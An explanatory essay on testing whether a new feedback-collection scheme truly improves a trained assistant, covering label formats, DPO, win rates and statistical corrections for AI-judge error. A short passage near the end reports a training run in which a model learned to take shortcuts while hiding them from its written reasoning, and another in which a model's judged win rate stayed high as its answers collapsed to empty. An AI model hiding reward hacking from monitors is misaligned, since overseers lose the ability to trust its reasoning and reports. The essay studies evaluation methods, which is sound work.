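# Showing that a change in feedback collection really improves the trained model

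## How labels become a trained model, and what a claimed improvement asserts

Companies train chat assistants in stages. A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing, which gives it knowledge but doesn't teach it to answer questions consistently well. Later stages use smaller amounts of more deliberate training, and one of them uses feedback. People or other AI systems record which of the model's responses are good, and a training method then makes similar responses more likely. These methods are usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although much of the feedback now comes from AI and some of the methods don't use reinforcement learning.

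An annotation scheme is the set of rules for collecting feedback. It specifies who labels, what question they answer, what scale they use, and what happens when they disagree. Developers often change the scheme, retrain, compare the new model with the old one, and report that the new one wins more often. Whether that result is good evidence for the new scheme depends on how labels become a trained model and on what the developers are claiming.

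### Collecting the feedback

In the simplest scheme, an annotator reads one response and scores it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a typical five-point scale, on which a 5 means correct, clear and notably helpful, a 3 means acceptable, and a 1 means incorrect or unhelpful. In pairwise choice, which is more common, the annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, which yields a preference pair.

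Pairwise choices are often recorded on a scale, so the term "five-point scale" can be ambiguous. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose between five options running from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Each point on that scale compares two responses, whereas a five-point rating describes a single response. Some schemes allow no ties. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) offered six degrees of preference with no neutral option, to encourage annotators to look for small differences instead of avoiding a choice.

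Ratings of two responses imply a choice between them, but that choice often differs from the one annotators make when asked to choose directly. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both ratings and choices for the same responses and found that the implied choice matched the direct one only about 41% of the time, for both human annotators and an AI annotator. Most of the mismatches involved ties. The ratings favoured one response and the direct choice favoured the other in about 14% of the human comparisons and 9% of the AI ones. In most of the other mismatches, the ratings tied and the direct choice did not. Wang and colleagues similarly found that when two responses had equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

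People also use rating scales very differently. In the aesthetic judgements that *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) analyses, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a scale of 1 to 5, and their share of extreme scores (1s and 5s) ranged from 10% to 81%. Annotators agreed somewhat more when they made pairwise choices, but those choices are noisy too. When ten participants in the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* experiment repeated their judgements three days later, they picked the same side again for 73.9% of their "much better" choices and only 58.6% of their "slightly better" ones.

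A scheme can also break quality into parts. Annotators for HelpSteer2 scored each response separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A rubric goes further and lists criteria for a single prompt. Lambert reproduces one for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibit. Its first criterion is that the response names exactly five, and later criteria include clarity and engaging language. Rubrics are used mostly by AI graders, which can check every response against ten criteria at little cost.

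Cost is the main reason for using AI labels. Lambert puts a single human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and an AI label at under a cent. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *AlpacaFarm* that GPT-4 agreed with human annotators 65% of the time, while humans agreed with each other 66% of the time. Even with similar agreement rates, the labels can have different kinds of error. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but have biases that can pass systematically into the trained model.

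Researchers also need a rule for handling disagreement between raters. Bansal and colleagues averaged three ratings and rounded the result, and took a majority vote on pairwise choices. Wang and colleagues had three to five people judge each pair and averaged the three closest judgements. They dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points or if the average was zero. Cohen's kappa, the standard measure of agreement between raters (1 is perfect), rose from 0.489 to 0.878, partly because the filtering had removed the hardest cases.

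The choice of rule for combining preferences can change which response ranks first. Suppose 51% of people prefer response P to Q, 51% prefer P to R, and 90% prefer Q to R. Under the Copeland rule from voting theory, which counts how many rivals a response beats by majority, P wins because it beats both. The Borda rule instead adds up all the votes each response receives, so Q wins because it loses narrowly to P and beats R by a wide margin. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, show that the standard training method ranks responses by the Borda rule, given enough data and a flexible enough model. Many developers take a majority vote before training, which in effect switches them to the Copeland rule.

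### Training on the labels

One route from labels to a better assistant goes through a reward model, a second model that learns to score responses. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. The standard way to train one on preference pairs is the Bradley–Terry model, which links scores to choices:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))

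Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two responses, r is the score from the reward model, exp is the exponential function, and P is the probability that an annotator prefers y₁. P depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when y₁ scores one point higher, and 88% when y₁ scores two points higher. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

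Ratings do not fit this formula directly. A team can train the reward model to predict the rating, as Bansal and colleagues did by minimising the squared error, or it can turn the ratings into pairs, for example by matching the highest-rated response to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. Conversion loses information because tied responses yield no pair, and a 5 against a 1 becomes the same kind of pair as a 4 against a 3. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues found that such pairs trained Bradley–Terry models rather poorly. They suspect that annotators who score responses one at a time are not thinking about how the responses compare.

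The quickest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection. The assistant generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This leaves the assistant itself unchanged. To change it, developers can fine-tune it on the highest-scoring responses or use reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the assistant towards higher scores while a penalty keeps it close to where it started. Halpern and colleagues point out that if the penalty is weak, a small difference in reward can move a lot of probability from one response to another, so minor errors in the reward model can grow into large ones in the assistant. Evidence that a feedback scheme produces a more accurate reward model is therefore not enough to show that it produces a better assistant.

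Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces the score r(x, y) with

β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to response y, π₀(y | x) is the probability under a frozen copy from before training, and β is a setting that controls how far the model may drift from that copy. Training then raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, pair by pair. DPO is cheap and simple, which made it popular in research. Its basic form gives every pair equal weight, so it makes no use of how strongly an annotator felt.

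### Measuring a win rate

Researchers usually measure the finished model by its win rate, the share of test prompts on which its response beats another model's. A tie normally counts as half a win. The opponent can be a reference model that stays the same across many experiments. Dubois and colleagues, for example, compared models against Davinci003, an OpenAI model of the time, on 805 instructions from five public test sets. Those instructions became the basis of AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark.

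A fixed reference is useful for ranking dozens of models, but it is an indirect way to compare two. If both models beat the reference on a prompt, or both lose to it, the result gives little information about which model is better. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tried 22 different references on a set of 750 prompts. Only 45% of the comparisons helped to separate a pair of models when the reference was OpenAI's o3, the strongest one tried, compared with 61% for the best choice of reference. They advise against using a reference when comparing three models or fewer. The remaining option is a head-to-head comparison, in which both models answer the same prompts and someone picks the better answer each time.

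Either a person or a judge, meaning a language model used in a person's place, can pick the winner of a comparison. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) treats the human preference as the truth and the judge's verdict as an estimate of it that can be biased in one model's favour.

Even with human evaluators, the result can depend on how they are asked to judge. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on pairwise choices, and used each for best-of-64 selection. When people compared the outputs with a reference response, selection by the choice-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 points and selection by the ratings-trained model raised it by 5.3. When people rated the outputs one at a time, the gains were 4.3 points for the choice-trained model and 5.0 for the ratings-trained model. That gap is too small for me to conclude that the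 ratings-trained model was better, but the choice-trained model no longer had a large lead.

### What the claim says

A team that reports "the new scheme produces better models" is making a claim about cause and effect. Call the old scheme A and the new one B. The claim is that the following quantity is above zero:

Δ = the average, over s and x, of Q(B, s, x) − Q(A, s, x)

Q(B, s, x) is the quality of the response to prompt x from a model trained under scheme B with seed s. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the data. The prompts x should be a fair sample of the prompts users will send the assistant. If quality is measured only by head-to-head comparisons, the corresponding claim is that B's expected win rate, over many pairs of training runs, is above 50%.

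The claim is about an average over seeds because it concerns a scheme, and a single trained model is one draw from what the scheme can produce. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) defines the effect of a change in training as an expectation over seeds with every other ingredient fixed. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) describes the corresponding ideal experiment, which is to train many models with the change and many without, and compare the averages. Few teams do this. Comparing one model trained with the change to one trained without it assumes that running the same recipe twice would give the same score, as *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) spells out. Strictly, the average should also cover fresh rounds of labelling, since another group of annotators following the same rules would produce somewhat different labels.

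"Every other ingredient fixed" is the harder condition to meet, because a new scheme rarely arrives alone. These things tend to change with it:

- The number of labels. Five responses to a prompt allow five ratings or ten pairwise choices. Bansal and colleagues paid $150 for 24,600 AI ratings and $600 for 46,500 AI choices. At those prices $150 would have bought only about 11,600 choices, so a volume-matched comparison (equal numbers of labelled examples) and a cost-matched one (equal spending) are two different experiments.
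- The prompts. Rules for ties and disagreements remove some prompts from the training set, and a different scheme removes different ones.
- The responses. Labels work best on responses from the model in training or a close relative, according to Lambert, so a team that labels again six months later will probably label the output of a newer model.
- The annotators. A new scheme may mean a new vendor, new instructions, or people who have had more practice.
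- The training objective. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on the same pairwise labels with three versions of the Bradley–Terry objective and got scores from 91.5 to 92.7 on RewardBench, a test of reward models. Their best model trained on ratings alone scored 93.0. The choice of objective moved the score by more than the final gap between the two label formats.
- Tuning effort. Lambert estimates that developing a training recipe can take 10 to 100 times the computing power of the last few runs. If the new arm (the models trained under the new scheme) gets a fresh search for good settings and the old arm keeps last year's, the new arm has an advantage that has nothing to do with labels.
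- The judge. If the team updates the judge, or rewrites its instructions to match the new labelling guidelines, old and new win rates no longer measure the same thing.

A team may reasonably count some of these as part of the scheme. If ratings are cheaper and the savings pay for more of them, a manager with a fixed budget will want to include that benefit, while a researcher who wants to know whether a model learns more from a rating than from a choice will want to exclude it.

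### A 54% win

Suppose a team has been training its assistant on pairwise choices. It replaces them with 5-point ratings of single responses, converts the ratings into preference pairs, and trains a new model with DPO from the same starting model as before. The team now has one trained model for each type of feedback. Both models answer the 805 AlpacaFarm instructions, and an AI judge compares their answers to each one. The new model wins 54% of the comparisons, roughly 435 to 370, and the team announces that ratings make better training data.

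The team may well be right, since a modest improvement in the labels would probably produce a modest win. But the same 54% could come from a judge that prefers the new model's style, from a lucky training run, or from a new dataset that happened to be larger, and it might not hold for a bigger model or for the assistant's actual users. The judge made pairwise choices, the format that favoured the choice-trained model in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, so the ratings-trained model's win is slightly stronger evidence for the team's claim. The team now has to decide whether to move its whole labelling budget to ratings, and researchers disagree about which of the other explanations it should rule out first.

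## The case for trusting win rates from an AI judge, once corrected

One answer is to keep the 54% and correct it. For the price of a few dozen human labels, an AI judge can compare two models on thousands of prompts. The judge will make mistakes, but if they favour each model equally often, they can't make the worse model win. A team can also measure the judge's error, including any bias towards one model, by paying people to label a small sample of the same comparisons.

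### Running the comparison

A head-to-head comparison between an old arm A and a new arm B goes like this:

1. Choose prompts that neither model has trained on, and generate one response from each model to each prompt, with the same settings.
2. Show the judge the prompt and both responses, without naming the models, and ask which response is better.
3. Ask again with the responses in the opposite order.
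4. Count a win if the same response is chosen both times. If the verdict changes with the order, count a tie.
5. Average over the prompts to get B's win rate.

The third step swaps the order of the responses to deal with position bias, a judge's tendency to favour whichever response comes first (or second). After the swap, a judge that always picked the first response would produce only ties, and so a win rate of 50%. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes biases from errors. A bias is a shift in the verdict caused by something irrelevant to the task, such as order, length or a confident tone, while an error is a failure to recognise the better answer. Swapping the order removes only one of the twelve biases the paper lists.

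AlpacaEval uses a cheaper version of this procedure. It shows the judge each pair once, in random order, and the judge gives a probability that the tested model's response is better than the reference model's. The win rate is the average of those probabilities over 805 prompts. In AlpacaEval 2.0 the judge is GPT-4 Turbo, which the *alpaca_eval* software page recommends for its low price and high agreement with human annotators. Arena-Hard-Auto is a similar but harder test. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* describes the automated pipeline that selects its 500 challenging prompts from large collections of real conversations. In the version documented on Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page, GPT-4 compares each response with one from a fixed 2023 model, GPT-4-0314, on a five-level scale.

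Claims about preference data often rest on these two benchmarks. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) used both to argue that DPO on a well-chosen 10% of prompts beats DPO on the full dataset. The 2026 research on judge error uses newer judges, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4 31B. It usually takes its human verdicts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one.

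### Length-controlled win rates

The first widely used correction was for length. AlpacaFarm did not correct for it because its human annotators also favoured longer answers. But once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, developers could raise their models' rankings by making them wordier. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length.

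They answered it with a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a probability from several factors. In simplified notation, the probability that the judge prefers the tested model's response to prompt x is

logistic( a + φ · tanh(d / s) + c · γₓ )

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. The term a is the tested model's overall advantage over the reference model. The middle term is the effect of length, where d is the difference in length between the two responses, s is the typical size of that difference, and φ is how strongly length affects the verdict for this model. The tanh function flattens out for large differences, so the second thousand extra words have less effect than the first. The last term allows for some prompts being harder for the reference model than others. After fitting the regression to the judge's verdicts, the researchers set d to zero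 for every prompt and average the predicted probabilities.

Correcting for length removed most of the reward for padding. Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo either to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, then compared the results with its ordinary answers. The raw win rate was 22.9% for the concise answers and 64.3% for the detailed ones. After the correction, the rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena also rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the evidence for that improvement is weaker (p = 0.07). Those models ranged from small open ones to the best of early 2024, so ranking them is much easier than telling apart two versions of the same assistant.

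The length-controlled rate also measures only part of what the team wants to know about a change in labels. If the new scheme taught the model to include useful detail, part of the real improvement comes through longer answers, and the regression removes it. The regression also uses no human verdicts, so it can't measure how much of the judge's preference for longer answers people share. Reporting both the raw and length-controlled rates makes sense. If B wins on one and loses on the other, the result depends heavily on how long its answers are.

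### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, first released in November 2025, gives a more general correction. It requires knowing how often the judge is wrong, but not why. Rogan and Gladen introduced the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

Let θ be the share of prompts on which people prefer B's response, which is what the team wants to know, and let p be the share on which the judge prefers it. Let q₁ be the judge's accuracy when people prefer B, and q₀ its accuracy when people prefer A. The judge can pick B correctly, when people prefer B, or mistakenly, when people prefer A. Adding the two cases gives

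p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives the corrected win rate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The denominator is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses at random, so the formula works only if the judge does better than chance. The team estimates q₀ and q₁ from a calibration set, a sample of comparisons that both people and the judge have labelled.

If the judge in the 54% example agrees with people 80% of the time, whether they prefer A or B, the corrected win rate is (0.54 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.34 / 0.60, or about 56.7%. As a check, on 1,000 prompts people would prefer B about 567 times, and the judge would agree on 80% of those, or about 453. People would prefer A on the other 433, and the judge would wrongly pick B on 20% of those, or about 87. The judge would therefore pick B 540 times in total, which matches the original 54%.

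When the two accuracies are equal, at some value q, the first equation simplifies to

p − ½ = (2q − 1)(θ − ½)

Shared errors cancel in the sense that they never change the winner, though they do shrink the margin of victory, here from 6.7 points to 4. If a team could be sure that its judge was equally accurate in both directions, it could treat the raw win rate as a cautious estimate of the real one. But a difference between the two accuracies can reverse the result. With q₁ = 0.85 and q₀ = 0.75, the same 54% corrects to 48.3%, and B loses.

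The formula needs a choice between A and B on every prompt, so it doesn't allow ties. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* has a version for more than two outcomes, but the team then has to estimate how often the judge gives each verdict for each human verdict, which takes more labels. It's simpler to use one forced choice per prompt, with the two responses in random order.

### How many human labels the correction needs

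A corrected win rate is uncertain for two reasons: the judge saw a limited number of prompts, and people labelled a limited number of comparisons. If n is the number of judged prompts, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of calibration comparisons on which people preferred B and A, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

θ ± 1.96 · √[ p(1−p)/n + (1−θ)² · q₀(1−q₀)/m₀ + θ² · q₁(1−q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

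The full version in the paper also adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, which makes the interval more reliable in small samples. Extra judge verdicts shrink only the first term under the root. Dividing by q₀ + q₁ − 1 widens the whole interval, and widens it more when the judge is less accurate.

With 805 judged prompts, 200 calibration labels split evenly, and 80% accuracy in both directions, the interval runs from about 46% to 68%, so the team can no longer say which model is better. Ignoring judge error would have given 51% to 57%, which looks like a clear win. Most of the extra width comes from not knowing whether q₀ and q₁ are equal, since 100 labels on each side are too few to rule out a gap of several points between them.

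*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives an example in which about 200 calibration labels bring the interval's width below 0.1, but the corrected score there is zero, far from the near-ties that matter here. At a true win rate of 56.7%, with a judge that is 80% accurate and has seen unlimited prompts, getting below the same width takes close to 700 labels. The paper also shows how to reduce the number of labels needed by collecting more of whichever type adds more uncertainty. This helps little in a close contest, because the best split is nearly even. A team also can't know which type a comparison is until someone has labelled it.

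If people are going to label hundreds of comparisons anyway, the team could skip the judge and average the human labels. According to the paper, with unlimited judge verdicts and a true win rate near 50%, the corrected estimate is more precise than the human average only if the judge's accuracy, again equal in both directions, is above ½ + 1/(2√2), or about 85.4%. A judge with 80% accuracy falls short, as did all seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, although Claude Opus 4.6 was close. On the easier AlpacaEval prompts, GPT-4.1-mini exceeded the threshold when used to estimate GPT-4's win rate.

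Better judges will help, but disagreement among people limits how much. AlpacaFarm's annotators agreed with each other 66% of the time, about what we would expect if people split 78 to 22 on every prompt. A judge that always sided with the majority would then match one person's vote only 78% of the time. To reach 85% agreement, a team would usually have to calibrate against the combined verdict of several people, which costs more per label.

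### A better use of the same labels

That comparison is unfair to the judge in one respect. The 1978 formula uses the human labels only to measure the judge's accuracy, and throws away what they say directly about which model people prefer. Prediction-powered inference keeps both. It starts from the average human verdict and adjusts it:

θ = (human average) + λ · (judge's average on the unlabelled prompts − judge's average on the labelled ones)

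If the judge favours B more often on the unlabelled prompts than on the labelled ones, the labelled sample probably understates B's win rate slightly, so the formula raises the estimate. The weight λ depends on how well the judge's verdicts predict people's. For a useless judge, λ falls to about zero, which leaves the human average. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that with a well-chosen λ no standard method does better on two-way verdicts in large samples, and that the 1978 formula always does worse unless the judge is perfect.

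The table applies each method to the 54% example, assuming that the human labels give a judge accuracy of 80% in both directions and a true win rate of 56.7% for B.

| Method | Judged prompts | Human labels | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge | 805 | 0 | 54.0% | 50.6% to 57.4% |
| 1978 formula | 805 | 200 | 56.7% | 45.8% to 68.1% |
| Human labels only | 0 | 200 | 56.7% | 49.8% to 63.5% |
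| Prediction-powered | 805 | 200 | 56.7% | 50.9% to 62.5% |

Only the prediction-powered interval both accounts for the judge's errors and excludes 50%. It would need about 150 human labels to do so, compared with about 210 for an interval based on human labels alone. Those numbers give only an even chance of detecting a lead this size, so a team that wants a good chance would need roughly twice as many labels in either case.

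Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for planning this kind of study. With N comparisons in all, m of them labelled by people, the human labels are worth as much as

m / (1 − ρ²(1 − m/N))

labels without a judge, where ρ² is the squared correlation between judge and human verdicts. In the 54% example ρ² is about 0.36, so 200 labels do the work of 280. Arawjo recommends a judge with ρ² of at least 0.4, and advises against using one at all below 0.2. The same guidance asks for at least 30 human labels per condition. That is enough for the method to behave properly but far too few for a close contest, because with 30 labels the interval in this example would extend about 14 points either side of the estimate.

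Real judges can fall well short of 80%. Chen and colleagues took 414 to 494 human votes on each of three pairs of models from Chatbot Arena and used a random tenth for calibration. When GPT-5.2 compared Claude Opus 4 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was right on 82% of the prompts where people preferred Claude and 64% of the others. For Claude against Qwen3-235B, the figures were 64% and 50%, not much better than guessing. Intervals from the 1978 formula were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, which made them practically useless. Prediction-powered intervals were 27 to 30 points wide, but averaging the 40 to 50 human labels alone would have done about as well, so the judges added little on these pairs. The raw judge scores were sometimes so far off that their intervals never contained the true win rate.

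Correcting with too few human labels can make rankings less accurate. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, GPT-4.1's raw verdicts ranked six models in the same order as human voters in 86% of trials. Correcting them with a tenth of the human labels cut that to 46%. With 40% of the labels in the calibration set, the corrected verdicts matched the human order in 75% of trials, compared with 61% for the raw verdicts. For Gemini 3 Flash, whose raw verdicts never matched the human order, even the smaller calibration set raised the success rate to 37%.

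### What has to be true for the correction to work

The correction's main assumption is that the judge is as accurate on the answers of the models being compared as it was on the calibration set. Human labels are expensive, so researchers may measure the judge's accuracy once and reuse the result for every new model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on exam questions with known answers, where two judges marked the answers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. The raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with one set of accuracy figures for both models put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The shared correction increased the error because the judge was close to guessing on Gemma's answers and considerably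 better on Qwen's.

A prediction-powered correction with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at 14.9 points. In mathematics, the two models were practically tied and a check for differences in the judge's accuracy was inconclusive, yet the shared correction still showed a clear loss for Gemma. Fiedler therefore treats a failed check as a warning but doesn't treat a passed one as enough to justify the shared correction.

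These judges marked answers one at a time, but the same applies to head-to-head comparisons. A team comparing two annotation schemes should take its calibration labels from the responses of the two models being compared, not from last year's pair or a public dataset. If people label a random sample of the test prompts, q₀ and q₁ describe the right comparison and reflect any favouritism in the judge's verdicts. Random sampling also means that the true win rates in the calibration and test sets differ only by chance. This answers the best argument for the 1978 formula, which is that it stays accurate when those rates differ, while prediction-powered inference does not. I therefore see little reason to accept the formula's wider interval.

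The team also has to keep the calibration labels out of the judge's development. If someone rewrites the judge's instructions after looking at where it disagreed with those labels, the judge will seem more accurate than it is. Even a judge that agrees closely with human raters needs the correction. In Arawjo's simulations, a biased judge had a kappa of 0.81 with human raters, conventionally "almost perfect", but comparisons using it still found a difference between equally good models about 37% of the time, against a nominal rate of 5%.

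Even a well-constructed confidence interval applies only to the two trained models, not to the feedback collection schemes used to train them. If annotators prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one, a judge corrected to match their choices will also prefer the wrong answer.

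## The case for measures that do not depend on the judge

Correcting an AI judge against human labels can show, at best, which model people would choose. Researchers who distrust win rates want other evidence as well. A preference is a single overall verdict, so a model can win it with a warmer tone or more formatting while its facts get worse. The risk is greater when AI also labels the training data, because training pushes the model towards whatever the labelling model rewards, and a similar judge will reward the same things in the evaluation. On this view, a real gain from better labels should also appear in comparisons by people who don't know which model wrote which answer, and in tasks whose answers a program can check.

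### What AI judges reward

By 2024, many papers on preference training reported little except scores from AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard-Auto and similar benchmarks. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked whether those scores correlated with better results on questions that have known answers.

They first compared how four tests ranked eight leading models of the time. The rankings from LiveBench and HELM, which use known answers, had a correlation of 0.94. Arena-Hard-Auto, which uses an AI judge, correlated at 0.81 with the human votes of Chatbot Arena, but only at 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM. Eight models are too few for precise figures, and the 95% interval around 0.40 runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.9. The human votes correlated only moderately with the two known-answer tests, at 0.65 and 0.68, so replacing the AI judge with people would probably still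 have produced rankings that differed from those tests.

Feuer and colleagues then had four AI judges score answers for style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness, and give an overall verdict. Across models, the style score had an average correlation of 0.999 with the overall verdict, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.73 for safety. This result is weaker than it looks, because a favorable overall verdict may itself raise the style score.

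A second experiment avoids this problem by changing the answers. The researchers made one type of change at a time to all of their top-scoring model's answers. A sarcastic tone cut the model's score by 96% and heavy compression cut it by 63%, but changing one important fact in every answer cut it by only 13%. Changing one fact is a smaller edit than changing the tone throughout, but most users would surely mind the factual error more. The judge was GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and current judges may well catch more factual errors.

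For a broader measure, Feuer and colleagues built SOS-Bench out of 19 existing benchmarks, with 152,380 test items in all. They treated world knowledge as a measure of honesty, instruction following as a measure of helpfulness, and safety tests as a measure of harmlessness. One model counts as better aligned than another only if it does better on all three. They scored three small models before and after DPO on UltraFeedback, a public set of preference data:

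| Starting model | Arena-Hard-Auto | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

The judged score rose each time and world knowledge fell each time. The 95% intervals for knowledge are about ±0.5 points, so those losses are small but real. The intervals for instruction following are about ±3.5 points, wider than any of the changes. The paper's summary states that judge preferences do not correlate with safety, knowledge or instruction following. Its table doesn't support that for safety, since the model with by far the largest judged gain also had by far the largest safety gain. It does support the narrower claim that a model can double its judged score while losing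 some knowledge.

Later training runs show that a model's win rate can rise without a loss of knowledge. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.7-Flash by reinforcement learning on writing, instruction-following and decision-support prompts. Its win rate on a newer version of Arena-Hard rose from 28.3% to 47.8%. Its accuracy also rose from 51.6% to 58.7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 90.1% to 92.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest. A second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, gained 7.9 points on Arena-Hard and stayed about level on the other two tests. Because knowledge can rise or fall as the win rate rises, a team has to measure it separately.

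### Choosing which pairs to label

Feuer and colleagues compared models with and without preference training. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of collecting feedback under the same labelling budget, which is closer to a labelling team's question.

They used an online form of DPO, in which the model in training keeps writing new answers, a judge labels some pairs of them, and the model learns from those labels before writing more. One arm picked the pairs at random. The other used active preference learning, which tries to spend labels where the model will learn most from them. It first estimates the model's uncertainty about each prompt x from M sampled answers:

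H(x) ≈ −(1/M) · [log π(y₁ | x) + … + log π(y_M | x)]

H is large when the model gives a low probability to each answer it wrote, which suggests that it could have answered in many other ways. The method keeps the prompts with the highest H, and from these it labels the pairs whose two answers differ most in the model's own implied reward, which stands in for a reward model's score in DPO.

The experiments covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction following, with four models of up to 7 billion parameters. Six judges provided labels: the reward models DeBERTa (weak), Skywork (strong) and Beaver (specialised in safety), and three sizes of GPT-5. Oh and colleagues ran each of the 27 combinations with three seeds. They recorded the trained model's win rate against the model it started from and its average change in accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, which mostly test common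 sense and science. According to their description of the metrics, the judge that labelled the training pairs also decided the win rate.

Active selection brought no consistent gain. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations, including all six that used a GPT-5 judge, where its lead ranged from 3 to 19 points. Each round of labelling and training also took about 181 seconds with active selection, compared with 9 with random selection. The study tested only one active method, so others may do better.

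When Llama-3.2-3B was trained for harmlessness, active selection finished 23 points ahead with DeBERTa as the judge but 7 points behind with GPT-5-mini. A team with only one of these judges could have reached either conclusion in good faith, depending on which judge it had.

The benchmark scores revealed a more serious problem. In the harmlessness experiments with DeBERTa, Oh and colleagues report win rates above 90% alongside accuracy losses of more than 10 points. The averages over seeds are less stark. Qwen3-1.7B with random selection won 97.9% of comparisons and lost 5.3 points of accuracy, while Llama lost 11.5 points but won only 73.7%. Llama's win rate varied so much between seeds that one of its three runs must have won only about 29% of its comparisons, while the other two won more than 90%. If that run also accounted for most of the accuracy loss, the win rate did reveal the failure.

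A better example is a result close to the 54% win. Over three runs, Gemma-2B, trained for instruction following with random selection and the Skywork judge, had an average win rate of 53.0%, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points. Its accuracy changed by an average of −9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 17.1. These figures imply that at least one run lost 19 points or more of accuracy, while all three win rates were between about 49% and 57%. Someone who looked only at the win rates could not have identified the broken model.

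In another run, Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness with the Beaver judge, and the average length of its answers fell from 206 characters at the start to 4 by step 300. From step 500, all 16 sampled answers were empty, but the win rate was above 70%.

Anyone who read a few of those answers would have noticed, and a careful company would be unlikely to release such a model. Better judges also seem to reduce the danger. In the runs with GPT-5 judges, average accuracy never fell by more than 0.1 points. For a well-run team, the more realistic worry is a loss of a point or two, as in the SOS-Bench results, which nobody will spot by reading a few answers.

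Training can also make a measure less informative by changing what the model reveals. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to figures from Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

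### Blind comparisons by people

Weng and colleagues checked their judges against people but used no human labels in training. GPT-5 wrote a rubric for each prompt, another model marked each answer against the rubric and gave it an overall score, and small programs checked exact requirements such as word counts. The reward combined these scores.

The check used 150 prompts from three benchmarks of open-ended tasks, each answered by a 7-billion-parameter model before and after training. Four AI judges compared each pair of answers in both orders. Three people compared the same pairs in random order, without knowing which model had written which answer, and could call a tie.

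| Majority verdict | Trained model better | Tie | Untrained model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four AI judges | 95 | 35 | 20 |
| Three people | 76 | 61 | 13 |

The judges and the people both clearly preferred the trained model, and by similar margins. People called more ties, but with a tie counted as half a win, the trained model's win rate was between 70% and 74% for individual judges and between 69% and 72% for individual people.

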